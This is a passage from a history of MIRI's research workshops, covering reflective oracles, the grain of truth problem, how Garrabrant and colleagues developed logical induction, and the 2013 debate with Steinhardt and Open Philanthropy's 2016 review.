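The four colloquium workshops were part of a series of talks and meetings that MIRI ran with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from 27 May to 17 June. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* reports that more than fifty people from 25 institutions took part, with about fifteen there on an average day. The speakers included well-known AI researchers such as Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi and Bart Selman. The series drew a much broader academic audience than the numbered workshops had. Attendees liked it but thought it needed more structure,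 and MIRI decided to make future events of this kind shorter and more focused, like its earlier workshops.

The numbered workshops resumed in August after a gap of 27 months, and lasted three days instead of a week. All the participants in the eighth workshop and most of those in the ninth had attended earlier ones. One topic at the ninth was the difference between predicting a human and predicting HCH, Christiano's idealised arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies who can each consult further copies. MIRI does not name a theorem from either workshop.

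MIRI added machine learning to the programme because it had adopted a second research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, led by Taylor. In August, MIRI (2016) announced that half of its research team would work on the new agenda while the other half continued with agent foundations. The new agenda concentrated on two areas where MIRI rated its progress in 2015 as "limited": error tolerance, or keeping a system safe when its designers have made mistakes, and giving a system the right goals. The workshops were for people with a background in machine learning, and dealt with long-term problems that they could already model in existing systems. This partly addressed the concern of Steinhardt, who had doubted in 2013 that AI researchers thought self-reference was important.

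Goodhart's law is one such problem. A measure that usually tracks what someone wants tends to stop tracking it once a system optimises for it strongly. At the August workshop, participants tried to model this formally to help design agents that optimise only mildly. In December they compared two ways of limiting how strongly a system optimises. Quantilization picks an action at random from, say, the best one per cent instead of always taking the best. Regularization, a standard tool in machine learning, penalises extreme or complicated solutions.

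People from outside MIRI made up eight of the eleven participants at the August workshop, but only three of the eight in October and five of the ten in December. The research also went more slowly than planned. MIRI rated its 2016 progress as "limited" on error tolerance and "weak-to-modest" on specifying goals, compared with "sizable" on logical uncertainty. It said the work was still at an early stage and its researchers had spent a lot of time writing papers. Soares considered the time spent on papers one of the year's main mistakes, although three years earlier MIRI had been writing up its results too slowly.

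### Reflective oracles

Apart from logical induction, the fullest theory that people in this programme produced between 2014 and 2016 concerns agents that reason about other agents as powerful as themselves. Fallenstein and colleagues introduce the difficulty of such reasoning with the game of matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ.

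No pair of choices is stable if both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code and predict each other correctly. If the first is going to play heads, the second will play tails, but the first would have predicted this and played tails too. Simulating the opponent can again lead to an endless loop. A device that can tell whether any ordinary program stops would not help either, because it could not in general predict programs that use the device.

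The usual solution in game theory is for each player to choose heads with probability 1/2. But game theory requires specifying the players in advance and treating them differently from everything else. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an agent that could treat other agents as ordinary parts of its environment, like rocks or clouds.

Their solution was an oracle that such programs can consult about each other. A question consists of a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if it obeys these rules:

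- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is 1, meaning yes.
- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is 0, meaning no.
- In all other cases the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

The last rule applies when the probability is exactly p, and it can also apply when M might run forever. For example, if M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never stops, the oracle may give either answer for p = 0.5.

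This freedom removes the liar paradox. Let L be a program that asks the oracle about L itself, with p = 1/2, and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were less than 1/2, L would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, making q equal to 1. If q were more than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 0, making q equal to 0. So q must be 1/2, where the oracle can answer at random.

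To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues used the same infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem as the November 2012 group. In their proof, each point lists the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each question and each program's probability of outputting 1. Like the 2012 proof, it needs strict inequalities.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be the payoffs of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program E models the world under each action and outputs 1 with probability

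(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

The probability that E outputs 1 is greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. For example, if action 0 is worth 0.8 and action 1 is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.4. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is greater than 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. Because the agent asks only one question and then stops, other agents can include it in their models of the world without getting caught in a loop.

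If two such agents play matching pennies, each must choose heads with probability 1/2. If the second chose heads more often, the first would always choose heads, and then the second would always choose tails. More generally, the agents' choices always form a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle therefore determines which one the agents play, whereas agents without an oracle would have to settle on one themselves. These agents are less cooperative than FairBot. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma both defect, because each compares its actions while holding the other's choice fixed.

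### The grain of truth problem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game will approach a Nash equilibrium if they update their beliefs about each other by Bayes' rule, choose the best action given those beliefs, and each start by giving positive probability to the strategies the others really use. Such a prior contains a "grain of truth". This condition can be hard to meet, because the others are also choosing the best responses to their own beliefs, and these responses may be more complicated than any strategy a player has considered.

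A small set of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma satisfies the condition. For each round t, the set includes the strategy of cooperating until round t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then always defecting. It also includes the version with no round limit, which never defects first. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent is using, the best response is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon and then defect, which is also a strategy in the set. If tit-for-tat is added, the best response may lie outside the set. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about the strategies in it. Several impossibility results had shown that some natural requirements conflict.

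Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, built such a set with a reflective oracle:

1. Take every environment that a program with access to the oracle can simulate. Some of these programs may never give an output, which leaves their probabilities adding up to less than 1. The oracle's answers to a series of questions with different values of p determine how to assign the missing probability, and all agents assign it in the same way.
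2. Give each environment a positive weight, with more weight for those that have shorter programs. The weighted average of their predictions is the agent's belief about what will happen. A program with the oracle can compute this average, so the average is itself one of the environments.
3. For any of these environments, a program with the oracle can act optimally. It compares the values of the available actions in the same way as the agent with program E.
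4. A world that contains several such agents is therefore also one of the environments, and every agent gives it positive probability.

Solomonoff's method of prediction fails at the second step because it uses only computable hypotheses. Its own predictions are not computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world containing another Solomonoff predictor.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approximate one in the limit. The program lists all possible questions. At stage k it chooses tentative probabilities for the first k answers, in multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It then runs the programs in those questions for k steps to check that the answers break none of the rules. If it cannot extend its choices to the next stage, it goes back and changes them. Each stage has only finitely many options, so every choice eventually stops changing,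 although nobody can tell when. It follows that a reflective oracle cannot be used to decide which programs stop, since its random answers hide too much information.

The 2016 paper also considers agents that don't know what game they are playing. For them, a grain of truth is not enough to ensure that they approach an equilibrium. For example, the first player in matching pennies might repeat heads, heads, tails while the second always plays heads. The first then wins two thirds of the rounds and the second one third. Either could win every round by changing strategy. But if both start out nearly certain that any change will bring them a reward of 0 forever, neither will change, so they never discover that they are wrong, even though they update their beliefs correctly.

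Thompson sampling solves this problem. An agent that uses it picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. This makes it try things that a purely Bayesian agent would avoid. In any computable environment, if all the agents do this, the probability that each is within ε of its best response approaches 1 for every positive ε. They need not be close to the best response in situations that never come up, because they cannot learn about those. The proofs for several agents are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

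Leike and colleagues presented their paper at a leading AI conference, and the Future of Humanity Institute described it, slightly prematurely, as resolving a longstanding open problem in game theory. In 2025 Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor from the 2016 paper, wrote that the earlier work had concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, and so "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supplied one and proved that Bayesian players who know which repeated game they are playing approach an equilibrium.

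It is hard to credit any of this to a particular workshop. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had all attended the April 2013 meeting, but Fallenstein had suggested the approach based on games a few weeks earlier, in an online discussion of the first workshop's draft. MIRI credited the theory of reflective oracles to a collaboration with Christiano, and the 2015 paper mentions no workshop. Leike met Fallenstein at or before the Oxford workshop in November 2013, and both attended the introductory workshop on decision theory in June 2015. The 2016 paper doesn't mention these meetings either. It thanks Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt, the contact for the MIRIx group in Canberra, where Leike was a doctoral student. The workshops and local groups probably helped these people meet, but there is no sign that anyone found the central idea or the proofs at a meeting.

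## 2013 to 2016: the path to logical induction

Scott Garrabrant, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, started thinking about this subject in June 2013 without any contact with MIRI. He wanted to know how to combine different probabilities for the same event. For example, an agent might give two statements different probabilities, then find a proof that they are equivalent and need to merge the two numbers. Over the following months he worked out a procedure for reaching coherent probabilities. It finds statements whose probabilities should add up to 1 but don't, adjusts them, and repeats. He conjectured that the probabilities would converge, but did not prove it.

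In December 2013 Garrabrant described the procedure to Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local Less Wrong meetup. Demski told him that it was either wrong or equivalent to Demski's own prior. Garrabrant later agreed, and thought he had been very lucky, because Demski was almost the only other person working on the problem. In April 2014 they started the first MIRIx group, in Los Angeles. They gave up on the procedure after noticing that learning "if A then B" could sharply lower the probability of B. Bayes' rule never does this, because "if A then B" is true whenever B is true, so learning it rules out only cases where B is false.

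### Guessing a first digit

In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI to discuss logical uncertainty with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano. One topic was giving probability 1/10 to the claim that some very late digit of π is 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed a more definite problem of this kind to the Los Angeles group and called it the Benford test.

Benford's law says that 1 is the first digit of about 30.1 per cent (log₁₀(2)) of the numbers in many naturally occurring collections. Mathematicians have proved that the powers of 3 follow the law. The test uses a sequence of enormous powers of 3. The first is 27, the second is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and the third is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion 3s. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) thought it unlikely that anyone would ever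 know the first digit of the third number. A program that has to guess quickly whether the nth number begins with 1 should therefore give a probability close to log₁₀(2). It passes the test if its probabilities approach that value as n grows.

A programmer could cheat by writing 0.301 into the code. The generalised test prevents this by covering every sequence of sentences that is quick to recognise and whose truth values no quick program can distinguish from independent flips of a biased coin. For each such sequence, the program being tested must assign probabilities that approach the coin's bias.

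The group searched for a suitable program for about six months before Garrabrant found one in March 2015. To choose a probability for sentence N, it tries many candidate values P and looks at short programs that pick out sets of sentences containing N. One of these short programs, Y, is a challenge to P, and another, X, is a reply. Garrabrant's program scores each reply by comparing P with the proportion of true sentences in the overlap of the two sets, as far as it has time to work this out. The score makes allowances for small samples and for a complicated Y, and penalises a complicated X. For each P, the program finds the best reply to every challenge and takes the worst of those replies' scores. It then chooses the P whose worst score is least bad.

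Suppose N belongs to a coin-like sequence S whose sentences are true with frequency p. If P is close to p, S is a good reply to every challenge, because every quickly recognisable part of S has a frequency near p. If P is far from p, S is a challenge with no good reply, because the overlap between S and any simple X also has a frequency near p. The chosen values of P therefore approach p.

Garrabrant thought this algorithm was "really hacky and ugly" and expected writing it up to be a chore. He asked Muehlhauser whether he could spend a summer at MIRI turning it into a paper, but became a contractor instead. In May 2015 he attended his first MIRI workshop, which included time for participants to write posts for the research forum. Writing these posts became a large part of how he motivated himself.

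### Two goals at once

While writing the paper, Garrabrant noticed a weakness in the algorithm. Its probabilities approach 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences, but nobody could show that they converge for sentences the axioms neither prove nor refute. Demski's prior did not have this problem because its approximations have limit coherence, meaning that the probability of every sentence converges and the limits are coherent.

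Limit coherence is weak on its own, because it doesn't constrain a reasoner's probabilities on any particular day. For example, a reasoner could give probability 1 to two contradictory claims, that a certain slow program outputs 0 and that it outputs 1, until it had finished running the program, and still be coherent in the limit. The paper on the Benford test ended with the question of whether a single method could pass the generalised test and also be coherent in the limit, and Garrabrant made this his next goal.

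Garrabrant took what he called the first noticeable step at the summer fellows programme in July 2015, where he defined inductive coherence, a stronger form of limit coherence intended to make the probabilities well behaved before they reach the limit. He had no algorithm for it, but a couple of months later Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's prior was inductively coherent. In November Garrabrant presented a much cleaner algorithm for the Benford test at a seminar in Berkeley. It combines the predictions of many hypotheses, each of which may make no prediction on some days. He joined MIRI full time in December, and in January 2016 he used a lemma of Taylor's to pass a stronger version of the test.

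The decisive idea came to him in February 2016 as he was walking to work. Both goals were special cases of a single requirement, that no gambler who starts with a finite amount of money and sees the probabilities each day can win an unlimited amount by betting whenever he likes. One kind of gambler can exploit probabilities that fail the Benford test, and another kind can exploit probabilities that are not coherent in the limit.

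Garrabrant told Demski and everyone at the MIRI office. Taylor was the first to point out that they could require the bets to change continuously with the probabilities, much as in the work on reflective oracles. That same day Garrabrant and Taylor proved that some assignment of probabilities resists all continuous gamblers, and that resisting them is enough to achieve both goals. They spent much of the next six months tidying the theory, but the first algorithm already had nearly all the properties in the final paper. For much of this time MIRI was unsure whether to publish it.

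MIRI held no numbered workshop between May 2014 and August 2016, so the breakthrough did not come from one. The local group and the summer programme produced earlier steps, and two employees who worked in the same office produced the last one.

### Beliefs as prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents the finished theory as a stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner posts a price for each sentence every day and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75 per cent.

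Meanwhile, a slow process adds to a list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain everything PA can prove in at most n characters. The reasoner has to find good prices for sentences well before they or their negations appear on the list.

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day, in time that grows at most polynomially with the number of days. The strategy states how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day's. Each way of making sentences true or false gives the trader's holdings a plausible value, provided it is consistent with the current list under the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

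**Logical induction criterion.** No trader's holdings have plausible values that stay above some fixed loss forever but rise without limit.

A reasoner that meets the criterion is a logical inductor. A reasoner that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents does not meet it. Suppose the sentence appears on the list on day 10, and one trader buys a share every day.

| Day | Shares held | Total paid | Lowest plausible value | Highest plausible value |
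|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 100 | 100 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50 and gains 50 cents every day from day 10 on. A reasoner that corrected the price on day 20 would lose some money to this trader but would not violate the criterion.

A trader can also profit from sentences that PA can neither prove nor disprove. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents pays $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least ten of those shares must be worth $1 each, so the trader is at least $5 ahead.

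The idea comes from the usual argument for coherence, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti published in 1931 and 1937. It relies on the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But anyone who knows a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can construct a Dutch book against the reasoner, so avoiding all of them requires knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 had called for a weaker requirement. Garrabrant and his co-authors supplied one by limiting the bookmaker's computing time. They also acknowledged earlier work that used prediction markets as a learning method.

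### How the algorithm sets its prices

The paper constructs a logical inductor in four stages.

1. **List the traders.** Pair every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that doesn't produce a valid strategy in time makes no trade that day. The kth trader joins on day k, so only finitely many are ever active.
2. **Give them budgets.** Make a copy of each trader for each whole number b, and scale down the copy's trades so that it can never lose more than b dollars. Winnings increase what a copy can bet, and a copy that has lost its budget stops trading.
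3. **Pool their trades.** Give the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b), and add up all the weighted trades. The pool can lose at most $2, because that is the sum of all the budgets multiplied by their weights. If some trader could exploit the prices, the pool could too, since it receives a fixed fraction of that trader's gains.
4. **Set the prices.** On day n, find prices at which the pool can gain no more than 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Its gains over all days then add up to less than $1. The pool therefore can't exploit the prices, and neither can any trader.

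The last stage, like the 2012 result on self-referential probabilities, depends on a fixed-point theorem. The proof defines an adjustment that adds to each price the number of shares the pool would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell. Any result above $1 becomes $1, and any result below $0 becomes $0. This adjustment is continuous because the trades are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the pool either doesn't trade in a given sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0, and none of these can make a profit.

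If the only trader in the pool were the one who buys a share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day, the adjustment would leave only a price of $1 unchanged. The trader would then pay $1 for a share worth at most $1, so the steady profit in the table would disappear.

Most strategies depend on the price. Suppose one trader buys 0.8 − p shares of a sentence at price p and another buys 3 × (0.4 − p), where a negative number means selling. Together they buy 2 − 4p shares, which is zero when p is 0.5. At that price, the first buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3. One of them will gain from the other, but the reasoner will lose nothing.

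A trader who kept buying "1 + 1 = 3" would at first push its price up in the same way, but traders have limited budgets. The algorithm learns because, when the list of theorems refutes the sentence, the copies of this trader lose their money and traders who sold the sentence have more to bet with.

Continuous trading strategies make stable prices possible for sentences about the market itself. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would balance the market. A continuous strategy that switches from buying to selling as the price rises must have a price at which it does neither.

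### What follows from the criterion

The paper lists seventeen properties that people have wanted in a system that reasons about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to have only two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and ten others followed. Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked a property, some trader could make unlimited gains.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price went below 40 cents and above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader with those two numbers in its code could buy one share whenever the price was low, sell it when the price was high, and make at least 20 cents each time. It wouldn't have to predict when the swings would come. It must never hold more than one share, because a trader that bought larger and larger batches could risk unlimited losses, which the definition of exploitation excludes. The final prices are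 also coherent, which achieves Garrabrant's first goal.

Garrabrant and colleagues think the main attraction of a logical inductor is that it learns to believe theorems before it can prove them. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose that a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but that no general proof of this exists. The statement that it does so on input n is easy to write down, and one can prove it by running the program. For large n, a logical inductor will price this statement near $1 on day n, even if the run would take far longer than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

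The inductor also handles sequences without a usable pattern. If no efficient method can predict certain very late digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 10 cents until the answer is known. The Benford test was meant to capture this property.

Calibration means that about 80 per cent of the sentences with prices near 80 cents are true. A logical inductor has this property whenever the proportion of true sentences converges. If the proportion keeps fluctuating, it returns to about 80 per cent infinitely often but may be far from it in between. The paper's example has groups of 1, 10, 100 and more sentences, where every sentence in a group depends on the same unpredictable digit. A good reasoner would give each sentence a probability of one half, but after a group of a billion true sentences it would look badly calibrated.

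Sentences that the theory can neither prove nor disprove get final prices strictly between 0 and 1. The consistency of PA is one of them, so a logical inductor over PA never becomes certain of it. The inductor does learn to expect that any particular search for a contradiction will fail. By Sawin's theorem of July 2013, a computable reasoner of this kind can't be certain of every true Π₁ statement without giving some true Π₂ statement probability 0.

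Logical inductors also have accurate beliefs about their own prices. One example is the sequence of sentences "my price on day n is below 80 cents", one for each n. The price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows, so closely that efficient traders can't predict whether it will be above or below. The November 2012 workshop had found the same kind of answer for W, the sentence that gives itself a probability below 30 per cent, but the workshop's probability assignment was not computable.

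Finally, a logical inductor trusts its later beliefs. The probability it gives a sentence today is close to the probability it expects to give it on a given later day. Supposing that it will later give a sentence a probability above 95 per cent, it already gives that sentence a probability of at least about 95 per cent. The theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold because it would be false with a sharp one. The sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below 50 per cent" shows why. Supposing that the later probability is 50 per cent or more, the sentence is false, so the inductor should not give it that probability now just because it will later.

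The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that acts only on proofs from having this kind of self-trust. Self-trust of this kind does not remove the obstacle for such an agent, because it guarantees that probabilities will approximately agree in the long run, not that a successor's next action will be good.

### What it costs

The algorithm is far too slow to be practical. Each day it goes through the possible lists of prices in order until it finds one that works, checking each against every relevant combination of true and false sentences. The paper doesn't give a running time, because the running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that the algorithm was not intended for practical use. They compared it to Solomonoff's theory, which is also impractical but, like many machine learning methods, combines many predictors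 and rewards the accurate ones.

The guarantees are also nearly all about what happens eventually, and no program can calculate how long one has to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for each sentence and each margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while watching for a price that was too low after the calculated day. The search would eventually find a proof of any theorem, and a sentence that is not a theorem would eventually have too low a price, because its final price is below $1. This would be a general method for telling whether a sentence is a theorem, and no such method exists.

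The theory still doesn't answer the question about twin primes from the December 2013 workshop. "Logical Induction" opens with a similar question, about how much Yitang Zhang's bound on the gaps between primes should raise confidence in the twin prime conjecture, but its theorems don't give a number. They rule out errors that a trader could exploit forever, while allowing almost any probability for a single sentence on a single day.

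One also cannot direct the algorithm to work on a particular question, such as the twin prime conjecture. It processes all sentences together and has no way to concentrate on those that matter for a decision. It is also unclear how well it reasons about false assumptions. In 1993 a mathematician could say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, namely that certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, everything follows from its negation. A logical inductor probably gives sensible answers before it receives a proof that an assumption is false, but the paper does not prove this. The same difficulty affects logical counterfactuals.

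A trader could exploit a reasoner that used the limiting prices from the first day and never changed them, so perfectly coherent beliefs fail a test meant to define good reasoning. This oddity probably matters less than it seems. Eisenstat did most of the work on an unpublished result about a weaker criterion that allows constant prices. Apparently, the weaker criterion admits no new algorithms if they must work with every possible list of theorems, as a general method should.

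### Publication and later use

The paper came out in September 2016. Its acknowledgements list Demski, Fallenstein, Christiano and Eisenstat, among others, as well as people from the summer fellows programme and the Los Angeles group. On 19 September, Yuan (2016) introduced it in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post on a group blog about mathematics, physics and philosophy. He hoped the theory would clarify the informal probabilistic arguments mathematicians use for and against conjectures. Yuan had attended two of the 2013 workshops, so he was not an entirely independent reader, but some of the people who replied to his post were independent.

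David Corfield, a philosopher who had written about degrees of belief in mathematics, was disappointed that the algorithm could not target a particular conjecture. He thought one of the most interesting questions in the field was what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture, and that much of the answer was analogy. In his example, someone is 50 per cent sure of a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. Setting the height to 0 should give the area of a flat ring, and a friend points out that it does. If there was a 10 per cent chance that the formula was wrong and would still pass this check, the person should now be 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent, sure. The person already knew the area of the ring and has learned only that the formula agrees with it.

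Mike Shulman, another reader, asked whether the algorithm could detect analogies. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a coauthor of the paper, replied that in one sense it could. If two sequences of hard statements are easy to write down and usually agree in truth value, the prices will come to reflect this. Shulman doubted that many real analogies take the form of two matching lists. Benson-Tilsen then argued that if mathematicians have some procedure for making good guesses, an efficient trader could presumably use it too, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate. This seems right in the limit, but it leaves the procedure unspecified. Yuan thought that how people use analogies was probably a question for cognitive science, whereas the paper was about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power should think.

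Critch presented the work to logicians at the University of Pennsylvania on 28 November 2016. His abstract for the *Logic and Computation Seminar* (2016) called the criterion "Garrabrant induction", a name some later researchers have kept. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) published a shorter version without proofs, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, in July 2017. It lists the twelve desirable properties logical inductors have and omits the five they lack or may lack.

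People who combine logic with probability have remained interested in the theory. At a workshop on that subject at Carnegie Mellon University in April 2025, Eisenstat argued that Garrabrant induction supports a distinctive theory of knowledge for reasoners who don't know all the consequences of their beliefs. Haydar (2025) reports in *Progic 2025* that Eisenstat applied it to inductive generalisation and to the problem of old evidence (how an already known fact can support a new theory). Corfield's cone example is a case of this problem.

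*Math for AI safety* (September 2026), an invitation to mathematicians, presented logical induction as a way to go beyond programs like FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof up to a limit and cannot use evidence that falls short of proof. A logical inductor can assign a probability to a statement before a proof is found.

The 2016 paper had also suggested a practical experiment in which standard machine learning methods would approximate the stable prices for a narrow subject and a collection of simple traders, to see whether the result learned to respect logic. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a related idea for language models, training a model against bettors of limited ability who look for Dutch books in its probabilities. It cites logical induction as an earlier definition of rational belief in terms of limited traders. Earlier researchers had measured how much a bettor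 could win from a language model's inconsistent answers, but had not trained a model against a bettor that learns. The training experiments use limited bettors but not the 2016 algorithm, whose search through all possible prices is still far too slow to run. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (November 2026), on the other main theory from this period, also cites logical induction.

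## 2013 to 2017: what critics and outside reviewers said

Critics of MIRI's research asked whether the mathematics was correct and new, whether it would help make AI safe, and whether workshops were a good way to produce it. They often failed to separate these questions, although a productive workshop can yield correct, original theorems that have no use in AI. Most of the argument was about usefulness, and it began among people who had attended the workshops.

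### Steinhardt, Christiano and Fallenstein in 2013

In *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, Muehlhauser (2013) asked why some theoretical advances come decades after the ideas they depend on. One of his examples was the first workshop's theory of self-referential probabilities, whose ingredients he dated to the 1940s. He thought such delays leave "low-hanging fruit" for people who know where to look, and that the September 2013 workshop on decision theory had found plenty.

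Steinhardt disagreed in the comments that November. In his own research, other people had usually explored his promising ideas before him. He thought MIRI had oversold the work on probabilities, and that its results looked easy because MIRI misunderstood how they related to existing research. Christiano, who had come up with the approach to probabilities, agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated its significance. He called his own contributions plausibly but not obviously significant, and defended the problem they addressed.

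Steinhardt first argued that people predict their own future behaviour reasonably well despite Löb's theorem, and he saw no reason why an AI should do worse. Christiano replied that if people can do something that no formal theory describes, there is something interesting left to understand. Nobody had a formal account of reasoning like "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". Another reader questioned the need for one, since an AI could extrapolate from its past behaviour as people do.

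Fallenstein answered with a thought experiment in which a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected the emulation to end up broken, end up with different values, or realise that ordinary reasoning could not make it confident enough to continue. For a 90 per cent chance of surviving a billion changes, the risk per change must be about one in ten billion. This calculation makes the strong assumption that the emulation can't notice and undo a bad change. Still, the human example shows only that some reasoning avoids the Löbian obstacle, not that it is reliable enough for an AI that rewrites itself. Steinhardt confirmed that this was roughly where they disagreed. He expected some form of reasoning to be closer to human thought than to logic and still be safe enough.

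Steinhardt's second argument came from program analysis, the field that proves facts about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, no method can answer any interesting question about behaviour correctly for every program. Analysts still succeed because they only need to handle the programs they care about. A reader who knew the field objected that undecidability causes constant trouble there, and that researchers cope by designing languages in which it can't arise. This objection seems to support Steinhardt, since it means researchers have found a way to deal with the problem.

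Fallenstein replied that MIRI's argument rests on Löb's theorem, not on undecidability. The obstacle appears even when the successor is a copy of the parent, so it doesn't come from the variety of possible programs.

Steinhardt then described an AI that considers replacing its procedure for choosing actions. It accepts a new procedure only if it can prove that the new one would always do better from some time on. This may be impossible to prove for an arbitrary procedure, but the AI can pick replacements that are easy to check. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list which groups might follow which. A computer can then check every path through the resulting diagram. More generally, the AI could demand a proof of safety with every proposed change.

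Fallenstein pointed out that MIRI's work starts from the demand for a proof. Steinhardt considered the scheme safe because he believed that a change with a proof of safety is safe. The AI has to make the same inference about its successors, and Löb's theorem prevents it from doing so. The designers can examine the first AI in detail, but the first AI can't examine the millionth, whose design will use principles that nobody yet understands, so it has to reason in general terms that each generation approves only safe successors.

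Fallenstein had the stronger logical argument, but the scheme with finitely many groups still works if the AI accepts only successors whose behaviour it can bound in advance. Another reader described an AI that bakes cakes in a box that also contains a button that kills a puppy, with a safety module that vetoes anything that might press the button. The reader asked whether the module would veto replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one. Presumably it would allow the change, because the AI can prove, without trusting anyone's reasoning, that both routines give the same output. The obstacle concerns changes that let a successor reach conclusions its parent can't foresee. Neither side showed how far an AI could improve without such changes.

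Steinhardt's third argument was that results about modal agents, the programs from the April 2013 workshop, came easily because MIRI had invented the subject and nobody else studied it. He compared this to making up mathematical objects in high school and proving things about them for fun. Christiano agreed that modal agents were a toy problem on which progress should be fast, but thought a nice theorem about them would make a fairly normal paper in theoretical computer science. MIRI did not invent the whole subject, because economists had studied programs that read each other's code since the 1980s. Outsiders have also worked on modal agents since Steinhardt wrote. He was right, though, that quick results in a new field are weak evidence that the field is important.

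He later said that his main objection was the lack of concrete examples. The examples he knew from AI and program verification all suggested that the obstacle would not matter. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, because nobody knew how to write down a real general AI. Another commenter, who worked on computer systems, suggested waiting at least a decade or two before judging whether MIRI's work had caught on.

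### How Open Philanthropy reviewed the research

In 2016 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, led by Karnofsky, considered funding MIRI. Few people had the background to judge MIRI's research, so it arranged an unusually thorough review of five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months:

- Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on a reflection principle in the theorem prover HOL
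- "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy about estimating answers that are too expensive to calculate
- "Inductive Coherence", about probabilities for mathematical statements that behave well as they converge
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", about making predictions when the outcomes arrive late
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up

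Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection of work that favoured newer staff, to learn what an additional researcher might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work with Christiano, one of its advisers. The review therefore left out the 2012 work on probabilistic reflection and the 2013 work on cooperating programs, two of the clearest results of the early workshops.

Of the five, the HOL paper has the clearest link to a workshop. It uses a version of parametric polymorphism, which workshop participants had improved in April 2013, and Kumar had attended the Oxford workshop that November. Inductive coherence and logical induction came from Garrabrant's work outside the numbered workshops. There is no sign that the other two papers came from a workshop, so readers can learn little from the review about what the workshops themselves produced.

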